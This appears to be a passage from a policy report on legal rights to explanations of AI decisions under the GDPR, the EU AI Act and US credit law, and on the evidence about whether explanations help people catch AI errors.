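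The most important of those other laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice confirmed that this is a genuine right to an explanation. A woman could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had judged her financially unreliable. The company that assessed her refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other defences.

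The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had produced the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

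The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with the AI's help. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation. So Article 86 adds most when a human makes the final decision, as participants do in most of the experiments on AI advice.

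American law has a narrower but much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score doesn't satisfy the Act's regulation. The duty applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer credit, published guidance that a lender can't avoid the duty by claiming that its algorithm is too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute, so it would remain if the agency withdrew that guidance.

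### Which duties apply today?

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules, including those for Annex III systems. Systems in regulated products had until August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but the final text set fixed dates.

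That text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 13 and 14, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Even after those dates, the duties will not apply to every high-risk system. A system already on the market by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. For example, a bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could avoid both articles as long as it makes no significant design changes. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14 where the product laws already give equivalent protection.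 Many of the experiments on doctors concern AI in such products.

It is harder to say whether Article 86 applies. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

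The exemption for existing systems adds further doubt because the Omnibus words it as an exemption from the whole Act, for deployers as well as providers. Read literally, it would let a bank refuse an explanation about an older model even after December 2027. An applicant who wants an explanation today has a much safer claim under the GDPR, if that law covers the decision.

The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which affects whether staff can use explanations. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. The duty already applies, and until Article 14 takes effect it is the Act's main protection for the skills of people who use high-risk systems.

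### What has to be true for each duty to work

Each duty depends on a claim about what people will do with the information. The last two rows of the table concern authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems in very large online platforms.

| Duty | In effect in December 2026? | Who receives the information | Purpose | What has to be true |
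|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | The deployer | Interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Deployers with this information rely on the system more appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Staff who oversee the system | Prevent or reduce harm | Staff who can interpret outputs and know about over-reliance catch dangerous errors and act on them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally yes, but its effect is uncertain | The affected person | Understand the decision and exercise other rights | People can recognise a wrong or unlawful decision from the explanation |
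| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | A person subject to an automated decision | Understand and contest the decision | People can tell whether they have grounds to object |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | The refused applicant | Learn the specific reasons | The stated reasons are the real ones, and applicants can use them |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Yes, for systems that the AI Office supervises | The AI Office | Check compliance | Explanations are accurate enough for inspectors to find a breach |
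| AI Act, Article 77 | Yes | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Enforce rights such as non-discrimination | The documents contain evidence of violations, and these bodies can find it |

An explanation can succeed in one row and fail in another. A short account of the main reasons for refusing a loan might show an applicant what to challenge, but also make the loan officer more willing to follow a bad score. An inspector might learn nothing from it about the thousands of other applications the model has scored.

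### Helping a professional decide

The experiments are most relevant to Article 14 and to the part of Article 13 about interpreting outputs. They provide little evidence that explanations alone make people catch more errors. Haag found only a very small average gain over AI-only support, and the written explanations for used cars did not help people reject wrong advice.

Under Article 13, a deployer receives much more than explanations, so these results do not refute it. A hospital could read that a system performs poorly on children's scans and stop using it for them. This would prevent errors without any radiologist spotting one. Experiments in which an individual judges 30 cases can't measure that benefit, because deployers decide where to use a system before anyone judges a case.

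The experiments described above also do not properly test whether awareness reduces over-reliance, because none of them randomly warned some participants about it and compared them with unwarned participants. In the study of coding agents, participants knew that the automatic checks were limited but still missed most of the hidden defects. Knowing that a system can be wrong may not help people much to tell which outputs are wrong.

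Article 14 also depends on staff being free to act on what they find. The Act requires that overseers be able to override the output, but this ability does not remove the pressures of workload and blame described earlier.

### Contesting a decision

In the experiments described so far, participants made decisions, predicted an AI's output or checked its work. No participant took the role of a refused applicant who had to find an error in their own file and win an appeal. We can learn very little about Article 86 or the GDPR from Haag's average, because an applicant has different knowledge and a different goal from those participants.

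Loan applicants know the facts of their own lives better than a loan officer does. Someone who earns £50,000 can see that a recorded income of £5,000 is wrong, while the officer may have no reason to doubt it. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help when people can verify them, showing applicants the data behind a decision should help them. But an applicant can't easily tell whether the model gave that data too much weight, or treated other people with the same income differently.

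The type of explanation matters too. In an example by Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. Suppose the bank has also wrongly recorded a missed payment, and would have approved the loan without it. The explanation is true, since a higher income would have outweighed the missed payment, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. The applicant would probably conclude that they need to earn more. A list of the data used would show the error, as would a copy of their personal data, which the GDPR also entitles them to request.

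The American approach has a similar weakness. A lender has to give only its principal reasons, and the official commentary on the regulation says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. That is a reasonable guess about how people read, but a list of four could leave out a fifth factor that was mistaken and changed the decision. An experiment could test whether a longer list helps people notice more mistakes or leads them to overlook them.

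Spotting an error is only one step. If people must ask for an explanation before they can contest a decision, the share of wrong decisions that get corrected is roughly

*share corrected* = *a* × *s* × *c* × *r*

where *a* is the share of wrongly treated people who ask for an explanation, *s* is the share of those who spot the error, *c* is the share of those who then complain, and *r* is the share of complaints that succeed. Suppose that a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If a fifth ask, half of those spot the error, half of those complain and 60% of the complaints succeed, the bank corrects 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of its mistakes, or 30 cases.

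With these invented numbers, a clearer explanation that raised *s* from 50% to 75% would correct 15 more cases. Sending an explanation to everyone, as BEUC recommends, would correct up to 120 more, though people who would never have asked for one may be less likely to read it or complain. Automatic explanations could therefore matter more than better wording, but confirming this would require real figures for each step.

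The last step, *r*, brings back the problem of over-reliance. The person who reviews a complaint may see the same AI score and plausible reasons as the original decision-maker. If the reviewer defers to that score and those reasons, an applicant could complete every earlier step correctly and still lose.

Explanations also let people choose whether to contest a decision, a purpose that doesn't depend on how often they win. BEUC points to *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. The need for information here is largely a matter of logic, because a person who doesn't know that a bank used the wrong income can't object on that ground. Whether explanations lead people to make good choices about appealing is an empirical question.

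### Inspecting a system

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to order companies to explain their AI systems and provide access to them. During an inspection, its officials can also examine records, question staff and copy documents, and the Office can appoint independent experts to help. Companies face fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Inspectors can therefore check an explanation that a refused applicant would often have to accept.

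They do need faithful explanations. In the earlier example of a recruitment model that marks down foreign names, the stated reasons would look sound, and an inspector would have to test the system to find the bias. The power to access a system may therefore be more useful than the power to demand explanations, although inspectors will often need an explanation of how the system works to design a good test.

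Public bodies that protect fundamental rights have a more limited power under Article 77. They can obtain documents that companies create or keep under the Act, by asking the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. An equality body could check a system's test results for differences between groups, which no single applicant can see. But companies have fewer such documents to hand over until the high-risk rules apply.

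Whether inspectors can find breaches in these ways is largely untested, since the studies of auditing described earlier involved very few people.

### How have interpreters of the law used evidence on people?

The bodies that have interpreted the right to an explanation have relied mainly on legal reasoning. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the GDPR and the rights that an explanation should let people exercise. Laws are normally interpreted this way, and experiments could not have settled what the law means. But the Court decided that information must be intelligible to the person who receives it, and whether a particular explanation meets that standard is partly a question of fact.

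BEUC also argues from law, citing judgments, legislation, a law journal article and consumer groups' publications, but no experiments on people. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that the content of an explanation should follow from the right it supports. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see the factors used. This is a strong argument that explanations are necessary for some rights, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient.

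BEUC goes further and wants explanations to help consumers identify biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. An explanation of a decision about one person would seldom reveal the first two, since both concern how a system treats many people. It might reveal that nobody reviewed the decision, if the deployer admits it. BEUC also wants people to be able to follow up an explanation with a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which could investigate what the individual can't see. A&O Shearman reports that consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026.

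The Austrian ministry for social affairs and consumer protection commissioned a broader project, *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025). It combined a legal analysis of Article 86 with discussions of ethics and social science, including a section on automation bias. The team applied the law to four practical cases, among them credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. They also held workshops with business and consumer organisations, and wrote separate manuals for companies and consumers. They observe that Article 86 doesn't tell companies in detail what to disclose, and that employees who receive requests for explanations often don't know how to handle them.

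Workshops are a sensible way to find out which questions consumers want to ask and which answers companies can realistically give, but they are weaker evidence of whether people can use those answers. The earlier experiments show that people may prefer an explanation, or feel that they understand it, without making better decisions. A consumer representative may find a sample letter clear, but they know it is an example and have no loan at stake. A refused applicant might read the same letter and miss an error in it.

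Technical standards are supposed to turn the general wording of Articles 13 and 14 into something a provider can follow. A company that complies with an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for what it means to enable staff to interpret an output correctly.

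## Should explanations be required while the evidence conflicts?

The evidence that explanations help people catch AI errors is weak, which is a good reason not to count them as a safeguard. It is a much poorer reason to withhold them from someone who has lost a job or a benefit and may need an explanation for a different purpose. People who argue about explanation requirements often have different purposes in mind, and they also disagree about who should have to prove what before an organisation may use an AI system.

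### Do institutions owe people explanations?

Some philosophers argue that institutions owe people explanations even if explanations don't improve accuracy. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases this right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules one lives under, plan around them and challenge mistakes. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. On this view, they had a complaint even if the model had judged them correctly, because they couldn't tell how to improve or whether to appeal.

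The right applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These institutions would have to give the general rules behind a decision, the reasons for those rules and what people usually have to do to get a different result. They wouldn't have to account for every calculation. People would have free expert help to understand the explanation.

An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows why knowing the general rule can be enough. The system averaged each person's yearly income over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the system counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and sent them a debt notice. Once they knew the rule, they could see the mistake and prove it with their payslips. Vredenburgh reports that publicity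 about the method did let people correct such mistakes without an explanation of each notice. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since people could check the rule against facts they already knew.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the public as a whole. People who authorise others to exercise power over them must be able to find out whether those others are using it properly. An explanation of the whole system may be enough for this, and institutions may only need to be able to give one on request. This argument doesn't depend on explanations making loan officers more accurate, so experiments on loan officers can't refute it.

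Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people want from it. An audit, for instance, would probably find more discrimination than applicants would by reading their own letters. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but they think these cases are too rare to support a right.

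Cordasco and Véliz argue that when nobody can fix the criteria for a decision in advance, demanding reliable, checkable explanations makes the decision worse. A panel choosing a research director might count each candidate's publications, because anyone can check the count, and so miss the best candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular cases. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base their defence of the right on trust.

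Vredenburgh's case for individual explanations is strongest where people would not otherwise know they have grounds for complaint. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what a red score implied. An audit might have found the problem eventually, but Behm could not have ordered one. Experiments on professional decision-makers can't measure how common such cases are.

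The right still depends partly on evidence. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, that people must be able to understand the true ones, and that an explanation can't overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, similarly argues that the test in medicine should be whether patients can use an explanation rather than whether they received one. So a right to explanation could be justified even if explanations were proven not to make doctors more accurate, but it would do little for patients who couldn't use them.

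### Should proof of accuracy come first?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. Suppose one AI system finds 92% of cancers and another, which is easier to explain, finds 90%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the second would miss 200 more cases. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, because current methods can't reliably explain individual predictions.

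This argument also addresses the worry about discrimination. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes Krishnan's point that one can detect bias by comparing outcomes between groups, without knowing how the model works.

Buijsman objects that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually stands between the AI and the patient. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. They also spent less time on the task, so the more accurate AI seems to have made them careless.

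Another of Buijsman's examples is less convincing. He reports that people judging hotel reviews scored 55.5% alone and 53.9% with an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. But if they switched to the AI's answer in the other 28%, regardless of whether it was right, their score should have risen to about 64%. It could only have fallen if they switched mainly when the AI was wrong, which seems unlikely, so Buijsman may have misinterpreted at least one of these figures.

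Telling staff how accurate a system is may not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), which Buijsman also describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. An accuracy figure can help a hospital choose a system, but it may do little to help a doctor decide whether to believe a particular output.

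None of this shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that current explanations usually fall short of what good oversight needs. His evidence better supports a revised version of London's view, in which a hospital would need proof that doctors make better decisions with the system, not only that the system performs well on its own. Explanations would then be worth including if they improved doctors' decisions.

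Buijsman's own solution is to avoid using AI in ways that leave people merely checking its outputs. An organisation could still use an opaque system for support, as long as a person could explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, an AI might find old test results that a doctor had overlooked. The doctor could then justify the diagnosis from those results without needing to know how the AI found them.

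### Should high-stakes uses be limited to simple models?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. She wants to avoid having to explain opaque models at all, because most explanations of a complex model are approximations and will sometimes misdescribe what it does. People can read a simple model directly. A lender could use a scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady income, subtracts 15 for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The applicant, the loan officer and a regulator could all see what counts and check the sum.

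Vredenburgh reaches a related conclusion based on the rights of the people affected. She thinks that when a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation can rule out opaque procedures that keep people from understanding how to comply with the rules.

Simple models may be less accurate, in which case the rule would lead to London's 200 missed cancers again. Buijsman cites several studies that failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a more complex model is more accurate, but those studies don't show that a simple model is always as accurate. Simple models probably lose the least accuracy on tables of data such as loan records. A scorecard can't write software or hold a conversation, so applying the rule strictly to language models would forbid all their high-stakes uses.

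Another objection is that people may not use a simple model well even though they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment that transparency made people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes. This is a serious problem if the person making each decision is supposed to catch the errors.

The conflicting evidence matters less if someone inspects the model before anybody uses it. A regulator who sees that a scorecard subtracts points for living in a particular postcode can order the bank to remove that rule before scoring any applicants, so the loan officer doesn't have to notice it. Experiments that measure only the loan officer's decisions would miss this benefit, which may be the best reason to prefer simple models.

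### Must agencies prove that human oversight works?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should not rely on people to check an algorithm without evidence that those people can do it. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that assess risk in criminal justice and child welfare.

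| Approach to oversight | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a computer | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token human step |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and the suggested measures seldom improve decisions |

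Twelve of the policies that restrict automated decisions let people request a human review afterwards. Green points out that this leaves the work of requesting a review to people the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

Some documents that call for meaningful oversight recommend explanations so that staff can understand the algorithm. Green replies that explanations haven't improved people's use of predictions, and Haag's later meta-analysis largely supports this. Green also argues that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong predictions.

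Green goes too far, though, in saying that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight these policies expect. The article reviews studies without pooling them, and one of those studies found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed AI. Human oversight seems to work in some settings and fail in others, which weakens Green's general claim and adds to the case for testing each use.

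### False security

Green's more original argument is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to use the tool in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. Green replies that if the court would not have allowed the tool without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. The court would have done better to ask whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to use at all.

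Oversight can also shift blame from the people who build or choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

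These cases show how false security could arise, but not how often it does. Green doesn't compare agencies that have oversight rules with similar agencies that don't. Without such rules, the Wisconsin court might still have approved COMPAS, and Detroit might still have bought the same system. The argument is plausible enough for a regulator to take seriously, but Green doesn't measure the effect.

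### Green's two-stage alternative

Green would require institutions to show that their use of an algorithm is justified. In the first stage, an agency would write a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the system was, and Green favours banning police use of facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much it can trust the algorithm and how much human discretion the decision needs.

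A trustworthy algorithm could work largely alone on decisions with clear rules, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that require discretion. If the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision requires discretion, or the algorithm is untrustworthy but the rules are clear, people would keep making the decision unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm improved it.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the staff after adoption, for instance by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

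In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and get the council's approval after a public meeting. Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using it.

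The main difficulty is finding enough participants. A reliable test can require hundreds of professionals, and a small town may have fewer than ten. Several towns could share one test of the same system, but Green notes that how people respond to an algorithm depends on how their workplace introduces it, so the shared results would still need some local checking.

Delay can also do harm. Existing human decisions may never have been tested, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. Testing only the new system leaves any existing mistakes in place. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways. Green also limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, which is sensible, since a town shouldn't need a trial before its staff can use software to sort email.

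### Should policy wait for better evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments can't simply wait for the science to settle, since waiting is also a decision. The tobacco industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation long after there was good reason to act. The available evidence is also biased, because researchers tend to study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose.

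The research on explanations has the same problem. A government that waited for good evidence on every question would wait longest on the ones that are hardest to study, such as rare failures and appeals, even if they mattered most.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they can produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

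Casper and colleagues expect companies to complain about the burden, and reply that major developers have already promised some of these things. Another worry is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, argues that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues find its milestones too vague and fear that others could use similar arguments to delay regulation. But the two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for independent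 researchers. They have also suggested deciding in advance how policy should respond to particular findings. For instance, a regulator could announce that it will stop requiring explanations for loan officers if a large trial finds that explanations lead officers to accept more wrong advice.

Casper and colleagues don't discuss explanation duties, and their argument fits some duties much better than others. A duty to record how staff use explanations and publish the results is clearly a process rule, while a ban on opaque models is a substantive one. A duty to show staff an explanation with every output looks like a process rule, but it can make decisions worse when the AI is wrong, as written explanations did for lay people judging moles. So we can't assume this duty has little downside just because it concerns process.

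Requiring everyone to display explanations might not produce evidence about their effects. If every bank had to start showing explanations on the same day, researchers would have no banks without explanations to use for comparison. If banks started at different times, researchers could compare them for a while. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for requiring tests of explanations than for requiring everyone to display them.

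### Who has to prove what?

Part of the disagreement is about what explanations are for. Experiments can show whether an explanation helps a loan officer catch errors or an applicant spot an incorrect income figure, but not whether an applicant deserves to know why the bank refused them. A legislator who thinks people have a right to reasons can keep that view despite Haag's average, but shouldn't cite the right as evidence that the loan officer will make fewer mistakes.

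The burden of proof matters most when results are uncertain. In Haag's most reliable studies, the interval for the benefit of explanations ran from just below zero to 0.14. If a regulator must prove a benefit before requiring explanations, this result would block the requirement, because the interval includes zero. If a company must prove that leaving explanations out would lose nothing important, the requirement would stay, because an effect of 0.14 could mean about 1.4 more correct decisions per hundred, using the same spread of scores as before.

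Larger experiments would narrow that interval, but we would still have to decide who should have to prove their case. A fair rule is that anyone who uses an explanation to justify taking a risk should have to show that the explanation reduces the risk. A hospital that wants to use an error-prone system because its doctors will read the explanations should have evidence that the doctors catch the errors. A patient who asks why the hospital refused treatment isn't putting anyone at risk, so they shouldn't have to prove that the answer will make doctors more accurate.

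The remaining dispute is whether a useless explanation is harmless. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 errors a year and doctors catch 300 of them, with or without explanations. If nothing else changes, the explanations waste some time but no more errors get through. But suppose managers count the explanations as a safeguard and cancel a second check that would have caught 40% of the remaining 700 errors. Another 280 errors would then reach patients, even though the explanations hadn't misled any doctors.

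Human studies can settle part of this dispute, and have already shown that some explanations lead people to accept more wrong advice. But they have not tested what managers do, because the researchers decide which safeguards each group has. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to hospital managers, with and without an explanation feature, and asking how much independent checking they would pay for. If managers chose to pay for less checking when the system had the feature, Green's argument would have experimental support, even if the explanations did not change doctors' decisions.

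## How could a requirement be written and tested?

If organisations have to show that an explanation reduces a risk, regulators need ways to judge conflicting studies and to test the specific system. Medicine has examples of both. Guideline writers grade conflicting trials with a method called GRADE, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of some medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate them safely.

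### How medicine grades conflicting evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised experiments starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. The rating then drops one level, or sometimes two, for each serious problem in five areas.

Risk of bias comes from flaws in how researchers ran or reported their studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises relying only on studies with a low risk of bias if they supply a good share of the evidence and their results differ from those of the high-risk studies. In one review, steroids shortened hospital stays for pneumonia by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials but by only one day in the low-risk trials, so the reviewers used the one-day figure.

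Inconsistency is unexplained variation between study results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) warns that the *I*² statistic can mislead, and suggests checking whether the studies would lead to different decisions. A difference between subgroups is a more credible explanation for the variation if researchers predicted its direction in advance and compared the subgroups within the same studies.

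Evidence is indirect when the people, treatment, comparison or outcome in the studies differs from the one in the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from covid-19. Trials from 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, but they became very indirect evidence about new patients after the virus changed. Evidence about AI can become indirect in the same way when a new model replaces the one that researchers tested.

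A result is imprecise if its interval is too wide to show whether the effect is large enough to matter for the decision. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. This result is precise if the smallest reduction that matters is five deaths per 1,000, but imprecise if it is ten, because the interval then includes effects too small to matter.

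Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Companies registered 74 antidepressant trials with the FDA, which judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

### Grading the evidence on explanations

The ratings below are informal GRADE ratings, not a published assessment. They concern explained advice compared with AI-only support for professionals at work.

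| | Average accuracy | Catching AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | Not assessed |
| Inconsistency | Down one | Down one |
| Indirectness | Down one | Down one |
| Imprecision | No change | Down at least one |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Not assessed |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

The rating for accuracy depends on what counts as an important gain. Suppose the smallest important gain is two percentage points, which is an effect size of 0.2 given the spread of scores used earlier. In Haag's low-risk studies the effect was 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. That is well below 0.2, so the claim to grade is that explanations make little or no difference to accuracy. The whole interval fits that claim, so imprecision doesn't lower the rating.

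Risk of bias doesn't lower it either. Haag's weakest studies reported a much larger benefit than the strongest, as in the pneumonia review, so the rule is to use only the strongest. Those make up 17 of the 33 studies and, judging by the width of their interval, probably more than half of the statistical weight. Participants also know whether they are seeing an explanation, which might make them try harder. But that would exaggerate the benefit, so it can't explain why the studies found so little benefit.

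The variation between studies is a bigger concern. *I*² fell sharply when Haag removed five unusual results, but Haag identified those results after seeing the data. Haag had planned to test whether the type of explanation accounted for the variation, and it accounted for almost none. Haag also ran Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, and found no sign of publication bias (*p* = .52). Such tests often miss publication bias, so Guyatt and colleagues prefer to describe it as "undetected".

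The evidence is direct for lay people doing short classification tasks, and its certainty is moderate. For a bank's loan officers, certainty drops to low because the task can change the result so much. If the bank considers a gain of even one point important, certainty is very low, because the interval is too wide to show whether there is a gain of that size.

There is much less evidence on catching errors. Haag pooled only accuracy. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found only 22 studies that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, and they didn't pool the effects of those 22.

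Individual experiments conflict. ChatGPT-5's explanations seemed to help students correct the AI's errors on logic questions, while the language model assistant for loans led people to accept more wrong advice. Fok and Weld's theory about checking answers might explain the difference, but they based it mostly on results they already knew. The maze experiments support the theory within single studies, so it would be a good one to test with a preregistered prediction.

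Most participants were also lay people who saw wrong advice in a quarter to a half of cases, far more than most professionals would see. The samples of wrong advice were also tiny, with each group in the logic experiment making only 80 judgements of wrong answers. A very low rating means that a new study could easily change the answer, not that explanations fail to help people catch errors. A regulator therefore can't approve a particular system based on the existing literature.

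### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator could require a provider to supply an explanation, to supply one with specified technical properties, or to show that the intended users do a specified task better with the explanation. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to pay or refuse housing benefit claims.

The simplest rule would require every recommendation to come with its main reasons. This is easy to implement, and an inspector can check it by opening the software. But a provider could comply with a stock phrase such as "based on your income and household", or put the reasons three clicks away. It could also have a separate language model write a persuasive justification unrelated to how the system reached its recommendation. The rule makes sense where people only need to receive reasons, provided it also requires those reasons to be true and specific, but it does little to help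 caseworkers catch more errors.

A technical rule might require the system's score to move by a stated amount when someone changes any fact the explanation lists as important. A computer can check this on thousands of claims overnight and repeat the check after every update. This suits an inspector, who needs to know whether the explanation gives the system's real reasons. A provider could game the rule by lobbying for a measure that favors its own method, or by tuning its explanations to the test claims. Even a real improvement may not help users, as the experiment with wavy lines showed. Guo and colleagues conclude that such technical properties are weak substitutes for measuring what people do.

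Under a performance rule, the provider would have to show that caseworkers catch more of the AI's errors with the explanation than without it. This tests the claim that matters, but it takes staff time and is slow to repeat. The provider could also skew the result in many ways, such as by planting obvious errors, recruiting the most careful caseworkers, or comparing explained advice with no AI help instead of with unexplained advice. It could run five tests and publish only the best one, much as drug companies once did with antidepressant trials.

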